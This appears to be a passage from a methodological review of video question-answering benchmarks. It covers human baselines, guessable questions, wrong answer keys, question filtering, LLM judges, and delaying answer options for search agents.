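Two of these benchmarks highlight a stricter score than plain accuracy, and in both the gap between people and models is wider on that score. In Zaranis and colleagues' benchmark, people lead Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10.7 points on single statements and by 20.3 points on pairs, where a solver must judge both statements correctly. In *Video-MME-v2*, people lead Gemini-3-Pro by 28.8 points in plain accuracy and by 41.3 points in the group score (90.7 against 49.4).

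*Video-MME-v2* presents the drop from accuracy to group score as a sign that models are inconsistent across related questions. This can be checked for the groups in which *N* correct answers out of four earn (*N*/4)². If a solver has accuracy *p* and its errors fall at random, the expected score is

*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/4.

Assuming accuracy is the same in both kinds of group, this gives 91.3 for people (*p* = 0.949) and 49.3 for Gemini-3-Pro (*p* = 0.661). The reported figures for these groups are 91.7 and 50.8. So the model is about as consistent as any solver that gets a third of its answers wrong. The gap between people and the model is larger in the group scores than in the plain accuracies because of the squaring, so it isn't additional evidence that the model is inconsistent.

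Combining several people's answers can also raise a human score. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority answer is right about 90% of the time. For VideoMemBench, Hu and colleagues avoided this effect by scoring each annotator's dialogue separately and averaging the results. This method is right when the model also gets one attempt.

### How many people, questions and videos

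MMVU's second-stage score comes from five people answering the same 120 questions. Its 95% margin is about ±2.7 points if the 600 answers are treated as independent, but closer to ±6 points if the five people tended to succeed or fail on the same questions. With only five people, the score is also a weak guide to how another group would do. Zaranis and colleagues' study covers all 868 pairs of statements, but only one person judged each film, so a low score on a film could reflect a confusing plot or an inattentive annotator.

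When videos are long, researchers are strongly tempted to ask many questions about few of them. LVBench has about 15 questions per video, and someone who has spent 68 minutes watching may as well answer them all. Twenty videos would then yield about 300 answers for under 23 hours of viewing, compared with 117 hours to watch all 103 videos once.

Those 300 answers carry less information than 300 independent answers would, because someone who loses track of what is happening in a video will get several of its questions wrong. If *m* is the number of questions per video and *r* is the correlation between answers about the same video, the effective number of answers is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With *m* = 15 and a correlation of only 0.05, the 300 answers are equivalent to about 176 independent ones. At 90% accuracy, this increases the margin of error from ±3.4 to ±4.4 points.

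Piercy and colleagues deal with this problem in their model tests by resampling videos. They repeatedly draw videos at random, keep all the questions for each one, and measure how much the score varies between draws. The same method works for human answers. If each person answers questions about several videos, the people should be resampled too.

### What guessable questions do to the gap

Suppose that people and models both answer a share *s* of the questions correctly without needing the video. On the remaining questions, people have accuracy *h* and the model has accuracy *m*. Their overall scores are *s* + (1 − *s*)*h* and *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*, so the observed gap is

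(1 − *s*)(*h* − *m*).

People and models score the same on the guessable questions, so including those questions shrinks the overall gap between them. If people lead by 12 points overall and the guessable share *s* is 0.4, their lead on questions that need the video is 12 / 0.6, or 20 points. For example, overall scores of 95% and 83% would correspond to about 92% and 72% on those questions. The correction never changes who is ahead, but it enlarges the uncertainty along with the gap, so 12 ± 5 points becomes 20 ± 8.

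The value of *s* has to be corrected for lucky guesses. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on Video-MME, the correction lowers *s* from the raw blind score of 58.2% to about 44%. A 12-point gap then becomes 21.5 points, rather than the 28.7 points the raw score would give.

The formula fails when people and models do differently on the guessable questions. Let their accuracies on those questions be *a* for people and *b* for the model. The observed gap is then

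*s*(*a* − *b*) + (1 − *s*)(*h* − *m*).

With the same 12-point gap and *s* = 0.4, if the model gets all of the guessable questions right and people get only 90%, the gap on the remaining questions is about 27 points instead of 20. This could easily happen on a knowledge benchmark such as MMVU, where a model may answer using facts that most viewers don't know. If people get all of the guessable questions right and the model gets 90%, perhaps because adding the video sometimes changes its correct guess to a wrong answer, the gap on the remaining questions is only about 13 points.

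This is why a model's blind score can't simply replace a human one. The correction also needs a blind score from people who haven't seen the video, which researchers have seldom measured. TVQA is an exception, and its human blind score corresponded to knowing 16% of the answers. A negative value of *m* or *h* is a warning sign that *s* is too high. For example, if *s* is 0.44 and a model with the video scores 40%, the model can't have answered all the guessable questions correctly.

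The correction is modest for Video-MME-v2. Piercy and colleagues' blind score for Gemini 3.6 Flash implies that the model can answer about 16% of the questions without the video and without guessing. If the same share applied to people and Gemini-3-Pro, the 28.8-point gap in accuracy between them would be about 34 points on the remaining questions. The formula works only for plain accuracy, so it shouldn't be applied to the 41.3-point gap in group scores.

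An auditor could also compare people and models directly on the questions that one model gets wrong without the video. The comparison should exclude that model, because the selected questions would be especially hard for it and would lower its score more than people's.

### Check questions that catch people who didn't watch

Paid participants may not watch an hour of video, particularly if they earn a fixed amount per question. A common safeguard is to mix in check questions with known answers and exclude anyone who misses too many. This works only if people who haven't watched the video usually get the check questions wrong.

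Suppose participants must get at least seven of ten check questions right. With four options and no clues, someone who guesses passes 0.35% of the time. If they can guess as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro does on Video-MME, they get 58.2% of questions right and pass about one time in three. A participant could reach that accuracy by pasting the questions into a chatbot, even if it may seem too high for a person guessing alone. The table gives the chance of passing, in percent, at different accuracies and cut-offs.

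| Accuracy per question | 7 or more of 10 | 8 or more of 10 | 9 or more of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (pure guessing) | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 45% | 10.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 58.2% | 33.8 | 14.0 | 3.6 |
| 90% (watched the video) | 98.7 | 93.0 | 73.6 |

Raising the cut-off is a poor solution because it also excludes honest viewers. With a cut-off of nine out of ten, a quarter of the people who watched the video would fail. Twenty guessable questions with a cut-off of 16 work better, since 96% of viewers and 3.6% of guessers would pass, but ten unguessable questions are better still and take half as long.

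Suppose one participant in five doesn't watch the video. After screening with the guessable questions and a cut-off of seven, about 8% of the remaining participants are people who didn't watch. With unguessable questions, the share is about 0.1%.

Counting questions can be poor candidates, even though their wording rarely reveals the answer, because question writers favour certain numbers. Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Time* that "3" was the correct answer to 90 of the 200 action-counting questions in MVBench, a benchmark of short videos, while "9" was correct once. GPT-4o, given only the text, answered "3" 88 times and scored 44.0%, nearly as much as the best video model they tested. Someone who always answered "3" would score 45%, and the table shows that one such person in ten would pass.

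A good check question has an arbitrary answer that anyone who watched the video would know. For the cooking video, an example is "What colour is the umbrella that the second guest leaves by the door?", with four ordinary colours as options. This works only if the umbrella stays in view for a while and nobody mentions it. The one second of smoke before someone opens a window would be a bad choice, since an attentive viewer could miss it. The questions should come from several parts of the video so that participants can't pass by watching only the first ten minutes. The correct answers should also be spread evenly over the options.

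Before using check questions, the researcher should try them on a few people who have watched the video and a few who haven't. These questions should not count towards the human score, since they are deliberately easy for viewers. Recording how long people spend also helps identify those who didn't watch. Someone who finishes a one-hour video's questions in nine minutes hasn't watched it at normal speed, but spending an hour on the page doesn't prove that someone watched the video.

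### When the answer key is wrong

Even a perfectly attentive person will lose points if the answer key is wrong. Piercy and colleagues had an outside company recheck all 1,549 LVBench questions using 34 annotators. For each question, the annotator wrote an answer in their own words and marked the part of the video that supports it before seeing the existing key. They then chose the option that matched their answer, if there was one.

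They found 19 questions unanswerable. Of the other 1,530, they changed the correct answer on 313 (20.5%), the wording of 137, and the wrong options of 356. Some questions had more than one of these changes, so the total number changed was 466.

If all 313 old answers were wrong, someone who understood every video perfectly would match only 79.5% of the old keys. The match could be higher, though, because some old answers may have been roughly correct. For 94 questions, the new correct answer is a different one of the original options. For the other 219, it is an option whose text the company rewrote. Some rewrites may correct a false statement, but others may only make a roughly correct one more precise, in which case a careful viewer would still have chosen the old key as the best of the four. The more common this second kind of rewrite is, the higher the expected match with the old keys.

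| Assumption about the 219 rewritten answers | Perfect viewer's match with the old keys (%) |
|---|---|
| The viewer always rejects the old key | 79.5 |
| No original option was right, so the viewer picks one at random | 83.1 |
| The old key was still the best option | 93.9 |

The model results suggest that many of the old answers were good enough. Gemini 3.6 Flash matched 84.1% of the old keys, which is higher than the first two rows. If it was right on 90% of the 1,217 questions whose answers didn't change, it must have matched the old key on about 192 of the 313 whose answers did. Random guessing would have matched about 78. The public keys may have been in its training data, which could explain some of this, so the argument isn't conclusive. But the simplest reading is that most of the 219 rewrites improved the wording of an answer that was already recognisable.

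A human score well above 80% on the original keys is therefore no cause for suspicion, but one above about 94% would need an explanation. The most likely explanation is that the people who answered had also written or checked the questions, and so shared the key's mistakes. They may also have answered only a small or especially clear sample of questions. Or some of the company's corrections may be wrong, which would raise the maximum score that someone answering every question correctly could get.

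The annotators who rechecked the answers saw the old key, which may have led some of them to accept doubtful answers and miss errors. They were also hired to find faults, so they may have rewritten options that were fine. Scores rose by 0.8 to 4.1 points under the corrected keys in every test that Piercy and colleagues ran, which would be unlikely if most of the corrections were wrong. But scores without the video also rose by about a point, so the new answers may be slightly easier to guess as well as more accurate.

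An auditor could settle much of this with little work by giving new participants only the 94 questions whose answer key changed to another of the original options. Participants should see the options but neither key. Piercy and colleagues have released the supporting time ranges, so participants could watch those parts first, then more of the video if they are still unsure. If they mostly choose the new answers, the old keys were wrong, and a human score of 95% or more against those keys can't come from accurate viewing alone.

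Readers also need to know which answer keys a score is based on. Piercy and colleagues' main LVBench results, including the 84.1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, use the published keys. With the corrected keys, and counting only the 1,530 answerable questions, Gemini scores 84.9%. Gaia, a proprietary agent they also tested, rises more, from 82.2% to 86.3%, which moves it from about two points behind Gemini to more than one point ahead. Piercy and colleagues don't treat this as evidence about which system is better, but it shows that checking the keys could erase or reverse a human lead of two or three points over a model.

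### A reporting checklist

The problems above suggest what a published human score should come with:

- the number of people, how they were recruited and paid, their relevant expertise, and whether any of them had written or reviewed the questions
- what they saw and heard, and how this differs from what the models received
- whether they saw the question before watching, and whether they could rewatch, take notes, search the internet or use an AI model
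- any time limit, and the median time per video
- the number of questions and videos, how they were chosen, and which questions were removed after people had tried them
- plain accuracy for individual people, next to any group score or majority vote
- a margin of error that allows for several questions sharing a video
- the accuracy of a separate group who answered without the video, with chance accuracy
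- the check questions, the cut-off, and the human score with and without the people who failed
- the version of the answer key, and who checked it

Releasing each person's answers, without names, lets readers recompute all of this when somebody corrects a key.

The whole report can fit in a paragraph. For an invented benchmark of 60 one-hour videos with ten questions each, it might read:

Thirty people recruited online each watched four videos with sound, and two people answered every question. None had seen the questions before the study. They read the questions before watching and could rewatch, but could not search the internet or use an AI model. The median time per video was 84 minutes. Individual accuracy was 88% (95% interval 84 to 92, resampling videos and people). Thirty other people, who saw only the questions and options, scored 41%, where chance is 25%. The best model scored 79%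 when given one frame per second and the sound, and 52% without the video. Two participants failed the check questions, and including their answers would lower the human score to 86%.

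## Selecting and rewriting questions so that the video is needed

If some of a benchmark's questions can be answered without the video, its developer can delete them, rewrite them, or change the answer format. Deleting them takes the least work because models can do most of it. But deletion changes what scores on the remaining questions mean, and a poorly designed filter can remove good questions and keep bad ones.

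### Filtering with six tests

Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Oasis*, filtered 24,416 items from 14 benchmarks. They ran six tests, each of which withholds something that a video question is supposed to need. Besides the question and options, the solver received:

- nothing else
- a transcript of the speech
- captions that describe eight stretches of the video
- the middle frame
- 128 frames in random order
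- individual frames, which a simple program compared with each option to find the closest match

Three models took each test, and an item counted as a shortcut if all three answered it correctly in any one test. After a partial human review, 11,332 items remained, which means 54% were removed. The later abstract of *Video-Oasis* gives the share as 55%.

The question and options alone were enough to answer only 2,751 items, or 11%, although a summary above that abstract on Hugging Face says that half of existing benchmarks "can be solved without visual input". The shuffled frames were enough for 8,280, or 34%. Those items may well need the video, though not the order of its events. Deleting them makes sense for a benchmark of temporal reasoning but much less sense for one that tests whether models recognize what is on screen.

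The share of questions kept also differed widely between benchmarks, at 24% for Video-MME and 57% for LVBench. The comparison is slightly unfair because LVBench had no transcript test, but a separate filter by Song and colleagues, which used no speech for any benchmark, also kept less of Video-MME (20%) than of LVBench (38%).

### Good items deleted by luck

The simplest filter has one model answer each item once without the video and removes the items it gets right. A model that guesses will also get 25% of the four-option items that need the video right, so the filter removes those too. Requiring three independent correct answers before removing an item reduces this loss to 1.6% (0.25³), but lets through more leaky items, which can be answered without the video. The table compares several rules, assuming that a model answers a leaky item correctly in 80% of runs.

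| Delete the item if the model is right in | Sound items deleted (%) | Leaky items deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| the only run | 25.0 | 80.0 |
| any of three runs | 57.8 | 99.2 |
| at least two of three | 15.6 | 89.6 |
| all three | 1.6 | 51.2 |
| at least four of five | 1.6 | 73.7 |
| all five | 0.1 | 32.8 |

Four out of five is probably the best of these for a small benchmark, because it loses no more sound items than three out of three and catches many more leaky ones.

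Each extra test makes it more likely that a sound item fails by chance. With six tests and three models in each, about 9% of sound four-option items would fail at least one test this way, even under the strict rule. Lim and colleagues also tried a lenient rule, which flags an item if any model answers it correctly in any test. It flagged an average of 92.7% of items, and they suggest that benchmark designers may have paid too little attention to whether their questions need the video. But the 92.7% is not evidence of shortcuts, because the lenient rule gives the models up to 18 tries at each item, and 18 independent random guesses among four options would include a correct one 99% of the time.

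These calculations assume that the models guess independently, but similar models often don't. As a rough check, the table compares the number of items that all three models got right with the number they could have answered without guessing, calculated using the correction for guessing from the section on blind tests. It includes five of the tests and leaves out the transcript test, which covered only some of the videos.

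| Test | Mean accuracy (%) | Items known (estimate) | Items all three models got right | Items caught by this test only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 35.1 | 3,100 | 2,751 | 362 |
| Captions | 43.9 | 6,000 | 6,703 | 1,308 |
| Middle frame | 41.8 | 5,300 | 5,882 | 847 |
| Shuffled frames | 51.8 | 8,600 | 8,280 | 1,758 |
| Matching options to frames | 32.3 | 2,200 | 4,309 | 1,394 |

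In the first four tests, the two counts roughly agree. In the matching test, the three programs were all correct on about twice as many items as they could have known the answers to. All three are variants of one program, CLIP, so they tend to pick the same option, and their guesses are often correct on the same items. Many of the 1,394 items that only this test flagged are therefore probably sound.

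Human reviewers checked the 1,758 items that only the shuffled-frame test had removed, and restored 804 of them (46%) because they depended on the order of events. The items an automatic filter removes therefore need checking as much as the items it keeps.

A filter can also fail because its blind reader is too weak, which is a risk with the 8-billion-parameter model used for SuperMemory-VQA. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini without images or video on a training set of 263,071 questions, and it failed 181,710 of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemini 3.1 Pro then took the same test, and at least one of them correctly answered 36,224 (20%) of the questions GPT-5-mini had failed. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, but a filter that relies on one reader still passes questions that another can solve.

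### From half a million questions to 840

Song and colleagues used a much harsher filter to build Video-Index, a benchmark assembled from existing ones. They started with 505,518 questions and screened the 381,614 that were multiple choice. Qwen3-VL-8B tried each question separately with the text alone, with the options alone and with a single frame. The smaller Qwen3-VL-2B tried it with 32 frames in order and again with 32 shuffled frames. The researchers deleted any question that either model answered correctly in any of these tests.

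These attacks removed 76% of the distinct questions. By coincidence, five independent random guesses among four options would also remove 76% (1 − 0.75⁵). Luck can't explain the whole figure, because the models' guesses surely overlapped and not all questions had four options, but the figure can't be read as the share of questions with shortcuts either. One of the five attacks isn't a shortcut, because a model that answers from 32 frames in the right order has used the video. Deleting the questions it solves makes the benchmark harder without making it depend more on the video.

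After further checks, 62,142 items remained. Claude Opus 5 examined the 3,000 hardest and checked their answer keys against the video, first using 32 frames and then 512. The final set has 840 items, 210 for each of four groups of abilities, with no video used twice. The items come from 76 benchmarks, but two benchmarks supplied 201 of the 840.

### What filtering does to scores

Removing the items that models get right necessarily lowers scores. Song and colleagues also tested models on an unfiltered sample from 107 benchmarks, which shows how large the effect is. The table gives accuracy in percent.

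| Model | Unfiltered, with video | Unfiltered, blind | Video-Index, with video | Video-Index, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 48.8 | 56.8 | 21.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 58.8 | 40.3 | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.1 | 39.1 | 9.5 | 1.4 |

The score of Qwen3-VL-8B, which was used for much of the filtering, dropped the most. Molmo2-8B is about the same size and was not used for it, but its score dropped nearly as much. Song and colleagues emphasise that Claude Opus 5 beats every open model on Video-Index by more than 37 points. On the unfiltered sample, it led Molmo2-8B by 8 points. Most of the larger gap probably comes from choosing items that small models fail. Claude Opus 5 may also have gained from being used to check the answer keys, since items would have been removed when it wrongly disagreed with the key. Any such advantage was not enough to put it ahead of GPT-6-Astra,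 which scored 79.3% to its 70.6% when both models could use tools to search the video.

The blind scores are also well below the chance accuracy of 29.7%, which means that the wording now favors wrong answers. Such low scores therefore don't prove that nothing leaks. In one Video-Index item, the video shows a butterfly's emergence played backwards, and the question asks what transformation is occurring. The two options are that the insect turns into a butterfly and that the butterfly turns back into an insect. Without the video, almost anyone would choose the first, which is wrong.

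Items that survive because a filter model such as Qwen3-VL-8B always answers them wrong are useful for exposing solvers that rely on a prior, but they open a new shortcut. If such an item has two options, anyone can run the filter model and choose the other option, which must be right. With four options, ruling one out raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. A developer can limit this by deleting only items that a model that hasn't seen the video answers correctly nearly every time, and keeping those it sometimes gets right by luck.

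### How filtering concentrates wrong keys

An item with a wrong key is hard for every competent solver, so a filter that favours hard items tends to keep it. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, which is close to the rate at which the recheck of LVBench changed the key to another of the original options. A moderate filter that keeps 46% of the sound items and 75% of the bad ones leaves 432 sound items and 45 bad ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 6% to 9%. A harsh filter that keeps 2% of the sound items and 10% of the bad ones leaves 19 sound items and 6 bad ones, which raises the share to 24%.

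Very low scores after filtering may therefore mean that the questions are hard, that the filter selected the questions that the models failed, or that the answer keys are wrong. On the items Lim and colleagues kept, where chance was about 26%, GPT-4o scored 27.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.7%, so their description of models as barely better than random guessing fits GPT-4o but not Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are old, and each received at most 128 frames, too few to capture many details in a long video.

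They argue that their filter didn't simply collect hard questions. They compared the remaining items with 6,609 questions that three strong models all got wrong, and found a 44.6% overlap. If this is a share of the remaining items, it is weak evidence, because three models guessing at random would all be wrong on 42% of them.

In a more convincing experiment, they gave the model Eagle2.5 the stretch of video that people had marked as containing the evidence. Its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.8% on the remaining items, but only from 78.0% to 80.8% on the items classed as shortcuts. If most of the remaining items had wrong answer keys, seeing the right footage wouldn't have helped so much. People still need to answer a random sample of these items to show how many have correct keys.

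GPT-6-Astra's score of 79.3% on Video-Index is some reassurance about the answer keys, since a model could hardly match that many if a large share were wrong. Human volunteers scored only 55.0%. Their scores in the four groups were 56, 68, 56 and 40%, all multiples of four, so there may have been as few as 25 items per group, or 100 answers in total, which would give a margin of error of about ten points. A low human score could reflect hard questions, hurried volunteers or wrong keys. One question is about how many price tags a shopper touched after closing a drawer. The key is four, and every system gave a different answer. Someone would have to watch the footage to tell whether the systems or the key is wrong.

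Sheikholeslami and colleagues discarded every question that GPT-4o couldn't answer in any of their tests, with or without frames. This removes most questions with wrong answer keys, but also sound questions that were too hard for GPT-4o. They kept the questions that GPT-4o could answer without frames, labelled them and reported them separately. Labelling is usually better than deleting, because later users can repeat the tests with newer models and change the labels.

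### Rewriting the options and linking the questions

Rewriting takes far more work. For *Video-MME-v2*, 12 annotators and 50 reviewers spent over 3,300 hours producing 3,200 questions about 800 new videos, or about an hour per question. The team chose recent videos, over 80% of them from 2025 or later, to reduce the chance that models had already been trained on them. They also tested Gemini-3-Pro on the questions without the video to find any it could still answer, and repeated the test whenever they changed a question.

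The eight options for each question are similar in length, and at least one wrong option must fit part of the evidence but contradict a detail of the correct answer. In the example of the second pot of rice, such an option might be "The first pot burned while the cook was on the phone." The solver then has to find out what the cook was doing, because neither general knowledge about rice nor a frame of the blackened pot is enough to answer the question.

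The questions also come in linked groups of four. Some groups test one ability in several ways. For a fitness video, one question might ask about the order of the exercises and another about the order of movements within one exercise. Other groups follow a chain of reasoning. In a film where a character fakes their own death, the questions ask first for the visible signs of death, then for details that don't fit, then for the purpose of the deception, and finally for the conclusion.

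Suppose a model gets the first, third and fourth questions right and the second wrong. It scores (3/4)², or 0.56, if the group tests one ability, but only the first answer counts if the questions form a chain. Group scoring doesn't make any single question harder to guess, and one linked question can reveal the answer to another. For example, a question about why the character faked their death gives away the earlier answers to anyone who sees the whole group at once.

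The redesign seems to have helped. Gemini 3.6 Flash appears to answer about 16% of the questions without the video or guessing, compared with 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original Video-MME. But these are different models, and 16% is still high for questions that passed a text-only filter. In Song and colleagues' screening, 57% of the Video-MME-v2 items survived, compared with 20% for Video-MME. Most of that difference could come from the number of options, since 51% of eight-option items and 24% of four-option items would survive five random guesses.

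### Two videos for one question

A more reliable way to block blind answers is to ask the same question about two videos with different correct answers. Song and colleagues describe NaturalBench, which does this with images. For the rice question, the second video would show a guest knocking the first pot over, and both videos would have the same four options. A solver that sees only the text has no basis for answering the two items differently, so it can get both right only by luck. If a pair earns credit only when both answers are correct, the language prior doesn't help.

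On the video version, NaturalBench-Video, the better of two strong blind readers beat chance by only 3 points, compared with 53 points on ALLVB, an ordinary benchmark of long videos. To get the second video for a clip of a few seconds, a developer can play the footage backwards or film the scene again, but it is much harder to find two comparable hour-long videos that differ in the right detail.

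Writers can also ask for information that no single frame contains. Song and colleagues mention *ViTexQA* (2026), a set of questions that require reading text across several frames. In the cooking video, a scrolling recipe might show the oven temperature at minute 3 and the baking time at minute 4. Answering "How long does the fish bake, and at what temperature?" would then require reading both.

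A question rewritten this way can't be answered from a single frame, but it can still fail the other tests. If the cook reads the recipe aloud, the answer is in the transcript. If only one option gives a sensible time and temperature for fish, a model can choose it without the video. The question can also be answered with the frames in any order, so it doesn't test whether a model follows events. Each rewritten question needs to go through all the tests again.

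### Open-ended answers and the choice of judge

Removing the answer options makes a question much harder to guess, but the score then depends on the judge that grades the answers. Piercy and colleagues had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, rate the same answers out of 100, with 80 as the cut-off for a correct answer. Each judge's ratings were very stable when they reran it, so the differences between judges aren't noise.

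The low open-ended scores on EgoSchema partly reflect where the researchers put the cut-off. The two judges gave Gemini 3.6 Flash's open-ended answers almost the same average rating, 58.2 and 58.0, but one judge rated 22.6% of them 80 or more and the other 30.2%. The same model scored 80.6% on multiple choice. When another model matched each open-ended answer to the closest multiple-choice option, it chose the correct option for 73.9% of them.

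The choice of judge can also change which system wins. On QBench-Video, the search agent AVP beat another search agent, Gaia, by 56.3% to 51.6% when Claude judged the answers, but Gaia won by 55.2% to 51.6% when GPT-5.4-mini judged them. Anyone who reports open-ended scores should name the judge and the cut-off, and have people mark a sample of the same answers.

### Hiding the options until the search is over

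Piercy and colleagues propose a compromise for agents, which are systems that search a video in several steps before they answer. If an agent knows the options from the start, it can search for footage that confirms one of them. Their method, Option-Delayed Replay, works as follows:

1. The agent receives the question without options, searches the video and writes an answer. The system records every step.
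2. The system restores the agent to a chosen step, with all its messages and search results up to that point.
3. It then shows the options. At the last step, the agent must choose one immediately. Halfway through, it may continue searching.

A program can then compare the chosen letter with the answer key, so no judge is needed. The table shows the results, in percent, for the three agents tested on LVBench.

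| Agent | Options from the start | Options halfway | Options at the last step | No options (two judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia | 82.3 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 58.7, 53.3 |
| DVD | 73.7 | 75.0 | 70.3 | 50.8, 46.0 |
| AVP | 76.3 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 47.2, 38.9 |

Across all six benchmarks and three agents, hiding the options until the last step lowered scores by an average of 1.1 points, with individual changes ranging from −3.4 to +1.3. Piercy and colleagues conclude that an agent can match ordinary multiple-choice scores without using the options while it searches for evidence.

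The authors work at OnDeck AI, a company that sells video AI, and Gaia is the company's own system. They tested Gaia as a black box and don't disclose how it works, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the experiment. But DVD and AVP are public and show much the same pattern, so the main finding doesn't depend on Gaia.

A more serious limit is that the options still help at the end. Gaia's accuracy on LVBench was below 60% without options and rose to 79.2% once it saw them, with no further searching. Some of that increase must come from strict judges, but some may come from elimination. An agent that found nothing useful could still choose the most plausible option, as a blind solver does. Option-Delayed Replay tests whether the options guided the search, not whether the item needs the video, so the items also have to pass a blind test.

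### Training on filtered questions

Leaky questions could do more harm in training than in testing, because training on them rewards a model for guessing from the text. Zhang and colleagues removed the questions that GPT-5-mini had answered in its single blind pass, which left 69.1% of the training set. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns from those that score well. The table shows average accuracy (%) on Video-MME, Video-MMMU and MMVU by the number of frames per video.

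| Model | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 54.6 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| Supervised training only | 50.9 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| All questions | 52.0 | 53.9 | 53.3 |
| Filtered questions | 56.8 | 58.5 | 59.5 |

The reported gain from filtering, up to 6.2 points, is the difference between the last two rows at 64 frames. The baseline for that gain is the model trained on all the questions, which did worse than the untrained model. Training on the filtered questions improved on the untrained model by 2.2 to 2.4 points.

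The full training set may have done harm for reasons other than its leaky questions. The model trained on all the questions is an earlier one, Video-R1, which first went through supervised training on worked examples. After that stage alone, it was already 2 to 4 points below the starting model. If the filtered model skipped that stage, as its description suggests, the two models differ in training method as well as in questions. The comparison lacks a control model trained in exactly the same way as the filtered model, but on a random 69.1% of the questions.

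Stricter filters helped little more than the simple one. One that used three models and kept 61.1% of the questions improved the average by 0.2 to 0.4 points, and another that kept 56.2% did slightly worse than the simple filter. Zhang and colleagues think the 56.2% filter removed too much variety. It may have, but the differences are small enough that they could come from chance variation between training runs. Losing sound questions by chance matters less in training than in a benchmark, because so many are left.

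### Choosing items to send to raters

The training result is a reason to spend some of the rating budget on questions that a model gets wrong without the video. This is an extrapolation, because Zhang and colleagues scored answers against answer keys and used no raters.

The sample should still include guessable questions. They are common in ordinary use, and when the obvious answer is wrong, a hurried rater is especially likely to miss the error. A sensible plan is to rate a larger share of the suspicious answers than of the rest. Suppose an employer has 1,000 answers and can pay for 100 full viewings. Two models disagree in 200 cases, and 30% of the answers under review in those cases are wrong, compared with 5% in the other 800. Fifty viewings from each group would find about 17 or 18 errors, compared with about 10 from a random sample of 100.

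The employer must then weight each group's error rate by the group's size. The raw error rate in the sample would be 17.5%, but the true rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%. Using the raw rate would be the same mistake as treating a score on filtered items as a score on ordinary ones.

Disagreement between models is also an easy way to find faulty questions. Lim and colleagues selected 666 items on which five models gave five different answers, and three annotators rejected 213 of them (32%) by majority vote. They also reviewed 477 items that one model had answered correctly from each of eight separate parts of the video, and rejected 197 (41%). Raters should review such items before anyone uses them to score a model or another rater, and they should write down their own answer before they see the key.

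Questions that pass both a blind filter and this human check can also serve as check questions for raters, especially if the wording suggests a wrong answer and the footage clearly shows the right one.
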